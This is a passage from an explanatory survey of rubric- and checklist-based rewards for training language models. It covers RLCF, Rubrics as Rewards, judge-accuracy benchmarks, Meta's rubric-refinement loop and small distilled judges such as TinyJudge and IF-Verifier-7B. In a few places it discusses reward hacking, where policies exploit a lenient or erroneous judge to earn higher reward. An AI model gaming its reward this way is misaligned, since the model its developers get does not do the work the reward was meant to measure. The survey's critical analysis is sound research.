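The researchers used this method to write checklists for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They call the dataset WildChecklists. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two responses to each instruction, and the 72-billion-parameter model graded both.

The judge scored each checklist item 25 times on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average became the item's score. If the model that wrote the checks was highly confident that a program could test the item exactly, the program's result (0 or 100) was averaged with the judge's average. For example, if the judge's average for "Does the apology mention the refund?" is 84 and the program finds the word "refund", the item scores 92. Code therefore counts for only half the score even on items it can check perfectly,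 whereas VERIF scores such items with code alone. The response's total score was the average of its item scores, weighted by importance.

Many pairs of responses were too similar to teach much. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, marked the response with the higher total as the winner, and trained the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO learns from fixed pairs and needs neither a reward model nor new responses during training. Write π for the probability that the policy gives to a response, π₀ for the probability under the model it started from, and β for a constant that sets how strongly the policy is tied to its starting point. The loss for a pair is

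$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss for reward models, except that it replaces the reward model's score with how much more likely the policy has become to write the response. The loss falls as the policy moves probability from the losing response to the winning one.

In RLCF, the judge scores all responses before training starts, so it never scores responses that the policy produces during training. RLCF is therefore a good test of whether checklists rank ordinary responses well, but a weak test of robustness.

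### Results against other judges and reward models

For comparison, Viswanathan and colleagues trained the same policy on pairs ranked in four other ways. Two used scalar reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and ArmoRM (8 billion). The third, the UltraFeedback method, had the 72-billion-parameter judge rate every response from 1 to 5 on four fixed qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty. The fourth had the judge give 25 overall scores, each out of 100, using almost the same prompt as RLCF but no checklist.

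The first three columns of the table measure how well the policy follows stated requirements. The last two show length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval and style-adjusted win rates on Arena-Hard, a similar test.

| Source of the rankings | IFEval (lenient matching) | InFoBench | FollowBench (constraints met) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 75.0 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
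| Skywork | 75.8 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 73.8 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.5 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| Judge without a checklist | 73.0 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| RLCF | 77.3 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

RLCF is the only method that improved all five scores, and it did best on all three tests of requirements. But the paper's title is too strong, because Skywork beat RLCF on both general tests, and ArmoRM and UltraFeedback also beat it on AlpacaEval. Checklists seem to work better for training a model to meet requirements, while a good reward model seems to work better for training it to write answers that people (or at least LLM judges) like overall. Some of RLCF's gains are also small, such as the 0.1-point rise in its IFEval score with strict matching.

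The most informative comparison is with the same judge model, given nearly the same prompt but no checklist. Training on this judge lowered four of the five scores and left the policy eight points behind RLCF on InFoBench. RLCF also used code checks, but these explain only part of the difference. On FollowBench, the policy met all of an instruction's constraints 71.4% of the time before training, 70.3% after training on the judge without a checklist, 73.8% with the checklist but no code, and 75.3% with the full method.

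The evidence is weaker for tone and style. RLCF raised the policy's score on FollowBench's style constraints from 87.3% to 90.7%, but so did scoring by code alone. The largest gain was on content constraints, such as a request to consider inflation in an answer about interest rates, where the score rose from 60.0% to 66.4%. That score fell when either the judge or the code was used alone.

Grading took 92 hours on eight H100 processors, while training the policy took about three. With five samples per item instead of 25, grading took 40 hours, and the policy did about as well on IFEval and InFoBench. On FollowBench, the gains became less consistent, with significant losses on constraints about content and about the situation described in the prompt. So a noisy score may be good enough for clear requirements, but ambiguous ones need more careful grading.

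### Rubrics as a live reward

Gunjal and colleagues train a policy on a judge's grades, using a method called Rubrics as Rewards. The policy writes 16 responses to each question, the judge grades them against a checklist for that question, and GRPO updates the policy using those grades. The researchers used about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question.

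They turned the checklist into a reward in two ways. In explicit aggregation, the judge decides on each criterion separately and a formula combines the verdicts. If criterion j has weight w_j, and c_j is 1 when the response meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are mistakes to avoid. Suppose the apology has four criteria: it mentions the refund (essential), sounds warm (important), gives a contact address (optional) and doesn't blame the customer (pitfall). The weights add up to 2.9, so an apology that meets every criterion except warmth scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. One that meets every criterion except the refund scores 0.66, which is high given that the prompt that generates the medical rubrics defines an essential criterion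 as one without which the response is invalid.

In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole list of criteria and gives one mark from 1 to 10. It can then treat a single failure, such as a missing refund, as decisive, but nobody can see how it weighed the criteria. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. In relative terms, it beat a plain mark out of ten by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Using the same general criteria for every question did worse than using criteria written for each question.

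The HealthBench gain calls for some caution because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards during training and graded the test, so it was not a reference judge. The GPQA result is smaller but doesn't have this problem, since its questions have known answers.

### Who should write the criteria

In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others.

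| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric from a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric from a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric from people | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone each added about eight points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added twelve. A model that had seen a good answer wrote criteria about as useful as human-written ones. A customer apology often has no reference answer, so the 32.0% row is probably the best guide to what a developer could expect there.

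The size of the model that writes the rubric mattered less. Without reference answers, the policy scored 34.2% with rubrics from GPT-4o and 31.9% with rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The importance labels didn't help, since the policy scored 37.2% with them and 38.8% without them.

One possible reason is that a criterion can matter to the user without being useful in training. If all 16 apologies mention the refund, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward, so GRPO can learn nothing from it, however high its weight. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the human weights for evaluation but shifts the training reward toward criteria that the current policy can learn from.

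Later methods improve the criteria by testing them. *Rubricon* (2026) refines draft rubrics according to how they score example responses, though it recommends that experts review the result. *RubricArmor* (2026) compared several ways of generating rubrics by using each for GRPO training on 2,000 WildChat requests. Every method improved all three policies on AlpacaEval 2. RubricArmor's rubrics raised the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by 56% in relative terms but beat the best rival method's rubrics by less than 7%, so most of the benefit came from having a reasonable rubric at all.

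### Smaller judges

A checklist should help a small judge most, because it replaces a hard question with several easier ones. Gunjal and colleagues tested this by training policies with judges of four sizes:

| Judge | Score with rubrics | Score with a plain mark out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 25.0% | 24.9% |
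| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 26.7% | 22.0% |

The smallest judge gained the most, 4.7 points, and with rubrics it trained a better policy than the 14- and 32-billion-parameter judges did. But the 14-billion-parameter judge gained almost nothing, so the evidence that rubrics help smaller judges more comes largely from one row. A second test supports the pattern. Judges scored 3,027 pairs, each made up of an answer approved by clinicians and a version that a model had deliberately made worse. Rubrics improved every judge's accuracy, and the smaller judges improved most.

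### How accurate judges are on a single constraint

All of these methods depend on the judge answering each question correctly. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MCJudgeBench*. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, respond to 141 instructions containing 653 constraints in total. People then labelled each constraint "yes" (met), "partial" or "no", and agreed closely where their work overlapped. Seven language models received the same instructions, responses and constraints, and chose from the same three labels.

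The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right about 85.8% of the constraints. A judge that always answered "yes" would have been right about 85.0% of them, because the labels show that the responses met 555 of the 653 constraints. Most of the judges scored below that 85.0%.

They were still more useful than a judge that marks every constraint as met, because they caught some of the violations. Macro-F1 shows this better than accuracy. For each label, F1 combines the share of the judge's uses of that label that were correct with the share of true cases it found. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the three labels, so the 33 partial cases count as much as the 555 met constraints. The last column of the table shows how many labels changed at least once when the judge graded the same response five times.

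| Judge | Reasons first | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | – | 85.0% | 0.31 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | 85.8% | 0.60 | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 82.8% | 0.64 | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | yes | 80.9% | 0.62 | 14.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | yes | 84.8% | 0.60 | 14.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no | 82.2% | 0.59 | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | no | 85.3% | 0.53 | 24.2% |
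| Llama 3.2 3B | no | 77.0% | 0.44 | 35.4% |

Judges did well on constraints that the response had met, worse on violations, and worst by far on partial cases. They labelled partly met constraints "yes" more often than "partial". Such lenient errors harm training more than strict ones do. An apology that is warm only in its first sentence would often get full credit for warmth, so training would not push the policy to fix the rest.

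Reasoning before the verdict improved macro-F1 for every model tested with and without it, but it often made the verdicts less stable. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 2.9% of its labels without reasoning and 14.1% with it. The two small open models were the least stable, and Llama 3.2 3B changed more than a third of its labels.

Averaging many verdicts, as RLCF does, would reduce much of the instability but not the leniency, because systematic errors don't average out. Stronger models released since these tests may do better. Results also depend on whether a judge sees the constraints together, as it did here, or one at a time.

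### Judges that prefer the model's writing

People can agree on whether a response meets a constraint. The quality of writing is harder to judge, and using a checklist can make the judgments worse.

In September 2026, Meta's AI researchers announced an experiment that *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes in full. The researchers took good computer-science papers and removed one section from each, such as the abstract or the introduction. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 wrote replacements of about the same length. The same two models then judged each replacement against the original in both orders, so that neither text gained from coming first.

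The judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. The researchers then had GPT-5.6 write a rubric for each missing section. With these rubrics, the model's version scored higher every time.

The rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey. A model that restates the whole paper in its introduction meets all of those criteria, while an expert who leaves the details for later loses points. A list of requirements helped in RLCF because the goal was to meet them, but writing a good section depends partly on leaving things out, which the rubric penalized. A policy trained on this reward would learn to write more of what people call "AI slop".

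This conclusion assumes that the expert's section was better. That is plausible for carefully chosen papers, but a published introduction isn't necessarily well written, and a strong model might sometimes improve on it.

The proposed remedy treats expert writing as the standard and adjusts the rubrics until they agree with it. It works in a loop:

1. The researchers collect passages by experts, and a model writes a competing passage for each from the same context.
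2. A second model revises the prompt that generates the rubrics. It sees where the rubrics favoured the model's text, and looks for changes that would raise the expert's score relative to the model's "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells".
3. The policy trains with GRPO on the new rubrics.
4. The loop starts again with the improved policy, until the rubrics can no longer tell its writing from the experts'.

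In a first trial, the researchers used 52 sections from 13 papers and held back five of the papers for testing. On those five, the original rubrics gave the experts' writing an average of 3.4 and the model's 7.6. After several revisions, the averages were 5.0 and 2.7. The new rubrics reward economy, careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose. But most of the change came from lower scores for the model, and a rubric can produce those by penalizing any habit that distinguishes models from people, whether or not it makes the writing worse. The model that revises the prompt is instructed to avoid such superficial tells, but the instruction doesn't guarantee that it will.

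The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B on the revised rubrics, with a much larger Qwen model as the judge. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports the results that Meta published in September, on a scale where human writing scores 10. On paper sections, the trained model scored 9.6 on the least favourable of three learned rubrics. On stories, it rose from 2.8 to 8.2, higher than every frontier model in the comparison. On Wikipedia articles, it rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9. GPT-5.6 did the final grading instead of the training judge, but the criteria still came from Meta's method.

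The September results included only 38 human judgments, all from blind comparisons. Researchers who compared sections written for their own papers preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times out of 18, and readers of the stories did so 19 times out of 20. Those margins are too large to be luck, and they suggest that the training improved the model's writing. But they only compare the model before and after training, so they don't show whether the expert originals were better than the text that the judges had preferred. Jason Weston, one of the researchers behind the work, announced it with the words "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)", but 38 judgments and a score of 4 out of 10 for Wikipedia articles are weak support for that claim.

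## Can very small models copy a large judge?

A large judge can grade almost any text, but in a training run it answers the same few kinds of question hundreds of thousands of times. A much smaller model could perhaps be trained to answer just those questions. Zeng and colleagues tried this with TinyJudge, a set of judges with 0.6 billion parameters each, about a fiftieth the size of a 32-billion-parameter judge.

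### A pilot study with large judges

They began by measuring how much a large judge adds to training. They trained policies on VerInstruct, the dataset behind VERIF, using its hard constraints alone, its soft constraints alone, or both. Code graded the hard constraints, and a judge graded the soft ones. The main judge was Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The table gives each policy's average score on five tests of instruction following.

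| Policy | Before training | Hard-only | Soft-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.56 | 57.85 | 55.18 | 57.26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 61.98 | 64.70 | 62.43 | 65.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.58 | 62.37 | 61.54 | 61.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.65 | 46.50 | 44.11 | 46.74 |

Soft-only training gave the smallest gain for every policy, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are currently unreliable as a direct source of reward. The table doesn't fully support this. Every policy improved even when the judge supplied the whole reward. Three of the five tests (IFEval, Multi-IF and IFBench) contain only hard constraints, so the average favours policies trained on hard constraints. Mixed training also beat hard-only training for two of the four policies. On CFBench, which includes soft constraints, mixed training scored 51 against hard-only training's 49 for the 7-billion-parameter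 Qwen and 25 against 22 for Llama, and the two methods tied for the other two policies.

Zeng and colleagues also suspect reward hacking, because the soft-only policy earned higher rewards during training than the hard-only policy but did worse on the tests. But the two rewards came from different graders for different constraints. A more lenient judge or easier constraints would also produce higher rewards, without any hacking. To tell these explanations apart, a reference judge would have to grade the same responses throughout training.

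### Judging constraints one at a time

The pilot's better evidence against large judges is a comparison with human labels. Three graduate researchers labelled responses to 100 CFBench instructions with hard constraints and 100 with soft ones. They rated soft constraints from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a pass. A fourth researcher settled the larger disagreements.

Zeng and colleagues report each judge's precision, which normally means the share of its passes that are correct rather than false positives. They tested each judge both with all of a response's constraints in a single prompt and with a separate prompt for each constraint.

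| Judge | Precision on soft constraints, judged together | Judged one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3% | 88.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 78.2% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.5% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.8% | 75.8% |

About a quarter of Qwen3-32B's pass verdicts were wrong when it judged the constraints together, compared with about a sixth when it judged them one at a time. All four judges improved when they judged constraints separately, though the sample is too small to make much of a gap of two or three points. On hard constraints, code reached 96.0% and no LLM judge exceeded 86.0%.

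Judges also saw all the constraints together in MCJudgeBench, which may partly explain why they were so lenient there. The obvious remedy is to grade each constraint separately, but that is expensive with a large judge. An average VerInstruct instruction has nearly five soft constraints, so it would need nearly five times as many calls.

### Which constraints teach the most

Zeng and colleagues next sorted the soft constraints into seven types and trained a separate policy on each. The untrained policy scored 44 on CFBench.

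| Type | What it covers | CFBench after training |
|---|---|---|
| Style | tone, atmosphere or persona | 50 |
| Structure | the logical arrangement, such as an ending that answers the opening | 50 |
| Semantics | ideas to include or avoid, and devices such as metaphor | 49 |
| Language | which language to use and when to switch | 47 |
| Layout | the look of paragraphs and lists | 46 |
| Spatial | where a given sentence or format must appear | 46 |
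| Linguistic | grammar, such as avoiding the passive | 45 |
| All seven | | 47 |

Training on style, structure or semantic constraints alone did better than training on all types together. The amount of data doesn't explain this, because style had the fewest constraints of any type. Zeng and colleagues suggest that models learn more basic patterns from these three types, though they say the reasons need more study. Or the judge may have graded the other types badly. Layout constraints, for example, can require three paragraphs of equal length, and language models are poor at measuring length.

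The differences are only a few points, so the exact ranking is uncertain. CFBench is also one of the five tests in the final evaluation, which means Zeng and colleagues chose the three types partly by their effect on a test they later reported.

### Building three specialists

TinyJudge has one specialist each for style, structure and semantics. The style specialist would judge the warmth of the shop's apology. Building the specialists takes four steps.

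1. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a large model from Google, adds a soft constraint of the right type to an ordinary request.
2. Several models, including Qwen2.5 models of two sizes and a small Llama, write responses of varying quality.
3. Gemini labels each response according to whether it meets the constraint.
4. A separate copy of Qwen3-0.6B learns to predict Gemini's labels for each type. It gives its verdict immediately, without writing any reasoning.

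During training with GRPO, code checks the hard constraints and the specialists check the soft ones. If h_n is 1 when the response meets hard constraint n, and s_m is 1 when it passes soft check m, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} h_n + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} s_m$$

where N and M are the numbers of hard and soft checks. An apology that is warm and under 100 words but omits the refund gets 0.5 for its two hard constraints and 1 for its tone, or 1.5 out of 2. VERIF would give it nothing for the hard constraints, because it requires all of them. So TinyJudge's formula can distinguish a near miss from a complete failure, which gives GRPO more differences to learn from. The maximum of 2 has no special significance, since GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

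### How large is the gain?

The paper's abstract says that TinyJudge outperforms "the baselines" by about 10% on average. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct show where that figure comes from.

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF | IFBench | CFBench | FollowBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.46 | 51.05 | 28.91 | 44.00 | 61.40 | 51.56 |
| Code only | 80.78 | 58.89 | 31.63 | 49.00 | 68.96 | 57.85 |
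| Code and Qwen3-32B | 79.48 | 57.08 | 30.95 | 49.00 | 69.74 | 57.25 |
| Code and TinyJudge | 82.81 | 64.90 | 35.03 | 54.00 | 70.88 | 61.52 |

Training with TinyJudge gained 10 points over the untrained policy, 4.3 over training with the Qwen3-32B judge and 3.7 over training with code alone. With a 32-billion-parameter policy, the gains were 6.6, 4.0 and 3.9 points, respectively. These are good results, because the small judges trained a better policy than the large one in both cases.

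It is less clear why TinyJudge did better than Qwen3-32B. Its largest advantage, nearly eight points, was on Multi-IF, where every constraint is hard and the two training runs used the same kind of code checks. On FollowBench, which includes soft constraints, the advantage was only about one point. One explanation is that errors in the soft reward also disrupt the learning of hard constraints, as the false positive did in the example of the four apologies, and a more precise judge would disrupt that learning less.

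A difference in training length may also explain some of the gap. TinyJudge's final policies come from step 400, while the pilot's published reward curves end at about step 125. Zeng and colleagues describe the experimental settings as identical, but the comparison runs may have stopped earlier.

The policies kept the quality that those of Pyatkin, Yoon and their colleagues had lost in code-only training. On WritingBench, a test of open-ended writing, the smaller policy went from 6.00 to 5.97 and the larger one from 6.12 to 6.39. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge changed by at most about two points.

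### Agreement with the teacher

The abstract also reports a 12% gain in reward precision. That gain came from specialists with 4 billion parameters, which reached 91.3% precision, compared with 79.5% for Qwen3-32B. The 0.6-billion-parameter specialists that TinyJudge is named after reached 85.2%, less than six points above Qwen3-32B.

These figures measure agreement with Gemini 3.0 Pro, not with people. Gemini's scores, averaged over five evaluations, served as the correct answers, and the specialists had trained on Gemini's labels. A specialist that copied all of Gemini's judgments, including its mistakes, would score 100%. Qwen3-32B had never trained on those labels, so the comparison puts it at a disadvantage.

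A rough calculation puts the small specialists' precision against human labels somewhere between 76% and 90%. It assumes that people agree with 88.7% of Gemini's passes, the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the pilot. Out of every 100 responses that the specialists pass, Gemini would pass about 85, and people would agree with about 76 of those. People might also accept some of the other 15. The specialists' precision is therefore probably higher than that of Qwen3-32B judging constraints together (74.5%), but it could be higher or lower than that of Qwen3-32B judging them one at a time (83.5%).

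### One judge or three?

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the specialists had to be separate. The table shows the policy's average on IFEval and CFBench with small judges of two sizes.

| Small judges | 1.7 billion parameters each | 4 billion parameters each |
|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, one per type | 67.35 | 68.81 |
| One judge for the three types | 65.54 | 66.81 |
| One judge for all soft constraints | 62.37 | 63.85 |

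Splitting the work among three judges mattered more than model size. Three 0.6-billion-parameter judges scored 68.41, almost as much as three 4-billion-parameter judges. They also beat the single 1.7-billion-parameter judge by nearly three points, although it has about as many parameters as the three of them combined.

With Qwen3-32B as the judge for the same three types, the policy averaged 64.24 on these two tests. Replacing Qwen3-32B with one distilled 4-billion-parameter judge added 2.6 points, and splitting that judge into three added another 2.0. Some of this advantage may come from judging one constraint at a time. Zeng and colleagues don't report a training run in which Qwen3-32B did the same, so their results don't show whether distillation adds anything beyond that.

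The single judge for all soft constraints did worst. The policy trained with this 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.85, slightly below the 64.69 from mixed training with Qwen3-32B, and scored 46 on CFBench, compared with 51. A small model seems able to replace a large judge on a few well-defined kinds of question, but in this experiment it couldn't do so across all soft constraints.

### Where the time goes

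Zeng and colleagues timed the first 100 training steps, and the average time needed to judge a response.

| Reward | Hours for 100 steps | Milliseconds per response |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 6.9 | 32 |
| Three 0.6B specialists | 8.1 | 69 |
| Three 4B specialists | 7.5 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.8 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4 | 302 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.4 | 360 |
| QwQ-32B | 25.8 | 412 |

TinyJudge cut training time to about a third of that with Qwen3-32B, and was nearly as fast as code. The 4-billion-parameter specialists were slightly faster than the 0.6-billion ones, which suggests that at this scale most of the time is spent on overhead rather than the judge's computation. The measured times per response are about six to eight times longer than the 10 milliseconds the paper claims elsewhere.

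Most of the time saved probably comes from leaving out the reasoning. Qwen3-8B is a quarter of the size of Qwen3-32B but took nearly as long, while Qwen2.5-32B, which doesn't reason first, took half as long. Qwen2.5-32B also trained almost as good a policy as Qwen3-32B, with an average of 57.04 compared with 57.25. A developer who switched to a large judge without reasoning would get much of TinyJudge's speed, but not its scores.

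The timings also leave out the fixed cost of TinyJudge, which includes Gemini's labels and the training of the specialists.

### Why VERIF's results look different

Peng and colleagues used the same dataset and found that a judge helped a lot. With code alone, their policy's CFBench score fell from 63 to 59, but with code and QwQ it rose to 72. In the TinyJudge pilot, hard-only training raised the CFBench score from 44 to 49, and adding a judge raised it only to 51.

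The instructions probably explain part of the difference. In their code-only run, Peng and colleagues left the soft constraints in the instructions but didn't reward them, so the policy could learn to ignore most of the constraints. Zeng and colleagues divided the data by constraint type, so their hard-only policy probably saw few soft constraints and had less opportunity to learn to ignore constraints.

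The policies also differed. Tulu 3 SFT, the main policy in VERIF, had been trained only on example answers, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was a finished chat model with less room to improve. The other policy in VERIF, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, fits this explanation, since the full method raised its CFBench score by only two points, compared with nine for Tulu 3 SFT.

Peng and colleagues' policies may also have had less time to exploit the judge. The team trained them on 32 instructions per step and usually kept a version from the first 200 steps, while TinyJudge's training used batches of 128 and a fixed stopping point. QwQ was also a slightly more precise judge than Qwen3-32B when both were given all the constraints together.

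However, the sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 74 on CFBench in one paper and 44 in the other, so the two teams must have scored the test differently. Neither team ran the experiments that would separate these explanations. But the results conflict less than the pilot's conclusion suggests, because adding Qwen3-32B to the code checks didn't lower the CFBench score of any of the pilot's four policies.

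### A 7-billion-parameter copy of QwQ

Peng and colleagues wanted a smaller judge because grading with QwQ took up about 80% of the time for each training step. Each step produced 512 responses, which QwQ took about 180 seconds to grade on eight H800 processors.

IF-Verifier-7B is a smaller verifier trained to copy QwQ's written reasoning as well as its verdicts. The training instructions came from VerInstruct-style data and two public datasets, and each was paired with a response from one of six models. QwQ checked each response step by step, which produced about 130,000 training examples. The model trained on them had 7 billion parameters and had itself been distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

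The next table compares policies trained with the three verifiers. All the policies started from Tulu 3 SFT, and code checked the hard constraints during training. SysBench tests whether a model follows the standing instructions a developer gives it before a conversation.

| Judge for soft constraints | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | SysBench | FollowBench | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 33.2 | 62.0 | 63.0 |
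| QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 54.0 | 54.7 | 68.6 | 72.0 |
| 7B model before distillation | 77.1 | 49.0 | 42.7 | 62.0 | 72.0 |
| IF-Verifier-7B | 80.0 | 52.7 | 49.5 | 68.8 | 70.0 |

IF-Verifier-7B kept about 70% to 80% of QwQ's gains on IFEval, SysBench and CFBench, and nearly all of them on the other two tests. Distilling QwQ into the 7-billion-parameter model made it a better judge on four of the five tests, but on CFBench the undistilled model did two points better.

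The new verifier graded a batch in 120 seconds on one processor, using a twelfth of the processor time QwQ needed but cutting the wait for scores by only a third. If grading with QwQ took 80% of each training step, the new verifier would shorten the step from about 225 seconds to 165. The verifier still takes time to write out its reasoning, but the developer could shorten the wait by giving it more processors.

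### Eight adapters on a small encoder

*DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) uses an even smaller judge, Qwen3-32B. The policy checks a factual claim against a document by breaking the claim into questions, answering them from the document, and deciding whether the claim is supported. The judge helps grade this process by answering narrow questions, such as whether the document contains the answer to a question and whether the policy's answer contradicts it.

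The researchers then replaced this judge with ModernBERT-large, an encoder with about 400 million parameters that classifies text but doesn't write any. They trained eight adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that specialize a shared model for different tasks. Each adapter learned to answer one of the judge's questions by training on between 1,200 and 250,000 of Qwen3-32B's earlier answers. Training all eight took about 24 hours on one H100 processor.

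They retrained the policy with the small judge and changed nothing else in the method. CoverBench and LLM-AggreFact are tests from outside the training data.

| | Qwen3-32B judge | Small judge |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 120 hours on two H100s | 48 hours on one H100 |
| Total compute | 240 GPU-hours | 48 GPU-hours |
| Accuracy on nine familiar tests | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| CoverBench | 62.5% | 61.0% |
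| LLM-AggreFact | 77.0% | 76.4% |

Compute fell by 80%, or by 70% including the 24 hours spent training the adapters. The adapters therefore save more compute in the first run than their training uses. But their training labels came from earlier calls to the large judge, which the calculation leaves out. A developer starting from nothing would have to make those calls too.

On the familiar tests, the untrained policy scored 83.7%. Training with the large judge added 2.6 points and training with the small one added 2.1, about 80% of that improvement. Roy Dipta and colleagues note that the small judge preserves about 99% of the policy's accuracy, but that figure includes the accuracy the policy had before training. They also describe their judge as ten times smaller than Qwen3-32B, but they count the shared encoder eight times. With the encoder counted once, the judge is about eighty times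 smaller.

This is a striking result for such a small model, but the task suits it. The questions have fairly definite answers, and most of the evidence is in the document. The policy also gets a separate reward for reaching the correct verdict on the claim, which limits how far it can go wrong by exploiting the judge's errors. Training a model to write warm apologies would lack this safeguard, because there is no known correct verdict on an apology's warmth.

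### Labels, scores, explanations and reasoning

TinyJudge and the eight adapters copy only their teachers' verdicts. These labels show which response is better, or whether a response passes, but omit most of the information the teachers could provide.

In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a scalar reward model gains when its teacher supplies more than choices between pairs of responses. They began with ordinary Bradley-Terry training of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GPT-4o's choices, then added three other kinds of information, one after another.

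The first was the size of GPT-4o's preference. If s is the teacher's score and r the student's, the new loss for a pair is

$$L = \big[(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))-(s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l))\big]^2$$

If the teacher scores two apologies 8 and 5, the student's scores should differ by 3. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only which apology the teacher preferred, so it treats slight and overwhelming preferences the same.

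The second addition was a better set of pairs. GPT-4o rewrote each losing response with as few changes as possible, so that the two versions differed mainly in what made one better. For example, it could change "We are truly sorry that you did not appreciate our care instructions" to "We are truly sorry that our care instructions were unclear". Both sentences have the same format, nearly the same length and the words "truly sorry", so those features do little to help the student tell them apart.

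Finally, the student also practised predicting the text of GPT-4o's own answers, so that learning to score wouldn't damage its general knowledge of language.

| What the student learns from | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labels | 70.3% |
| Scores added | 72.7% |
| Rewritten pairs added | 76.8% |
| The teacher's answers added | 79.5% |

The rewritten pairs made the biggest difference. The teacher has to write and score responses as well as choose between them, but all of this extra work happens before the policy's training starts. The finished reward model is as fast as one trained on labels alone.

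A teacher can also explain its verdicts. In Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges*, researchers at Apple had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, assess texts on several criteria and explain each assessment briefly. One small module learned to write such explanations. A second learned to predict the rating that a person had given, using the text and the explanation. The first module then had further training by reinforcement learning, with the reward

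$$R = \log P(\text{human rating} \mid \text{text, explanation})$$

where P is the probability that the second module assigns to the real rating. An explanation therefore earns a high reward if it helps to predict what people thought, whether or not the teacher would have written it.

The small judge's ratings of the accuracy of news summaries had a rank correlation of 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with 0.44 for the teacher and 0.25 for a model trained on ratings without explanations. (A rank correlation of 1 means two sets of ratings put the texts in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.) The small modules were built on a model with 9 billion parameters and had trained on summaries of Reddit posts, so the skill carried over to another kind of text. But these correlations only measure grading, and a judge that grades well may still train a poor policy.

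The most a small model can copy from a large judge is its reasoning. IF-Verifier-7B learned from reasoning that QwQ had already written. The weakness is that the student trains on the teacher's text but must continue its own text when it judges. If it makes a mistake early on, it may never have seen an example of how to recover.

Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, have the student write the reasoning and the teacher assess it one token at a time. If p is the student's probability for the token it wrote and q is the teacher's probability for that token in the same place, the training signal is

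$$a = \log q - \log p$$

limited to a fixed range. The student becomes more likely to write tokens that the teacher finds more probable than it does, and less likely to write the others. So the teacher can correct a bad step in the middle of the reasoning, whereas a reward for the final verdict treats every step alike.

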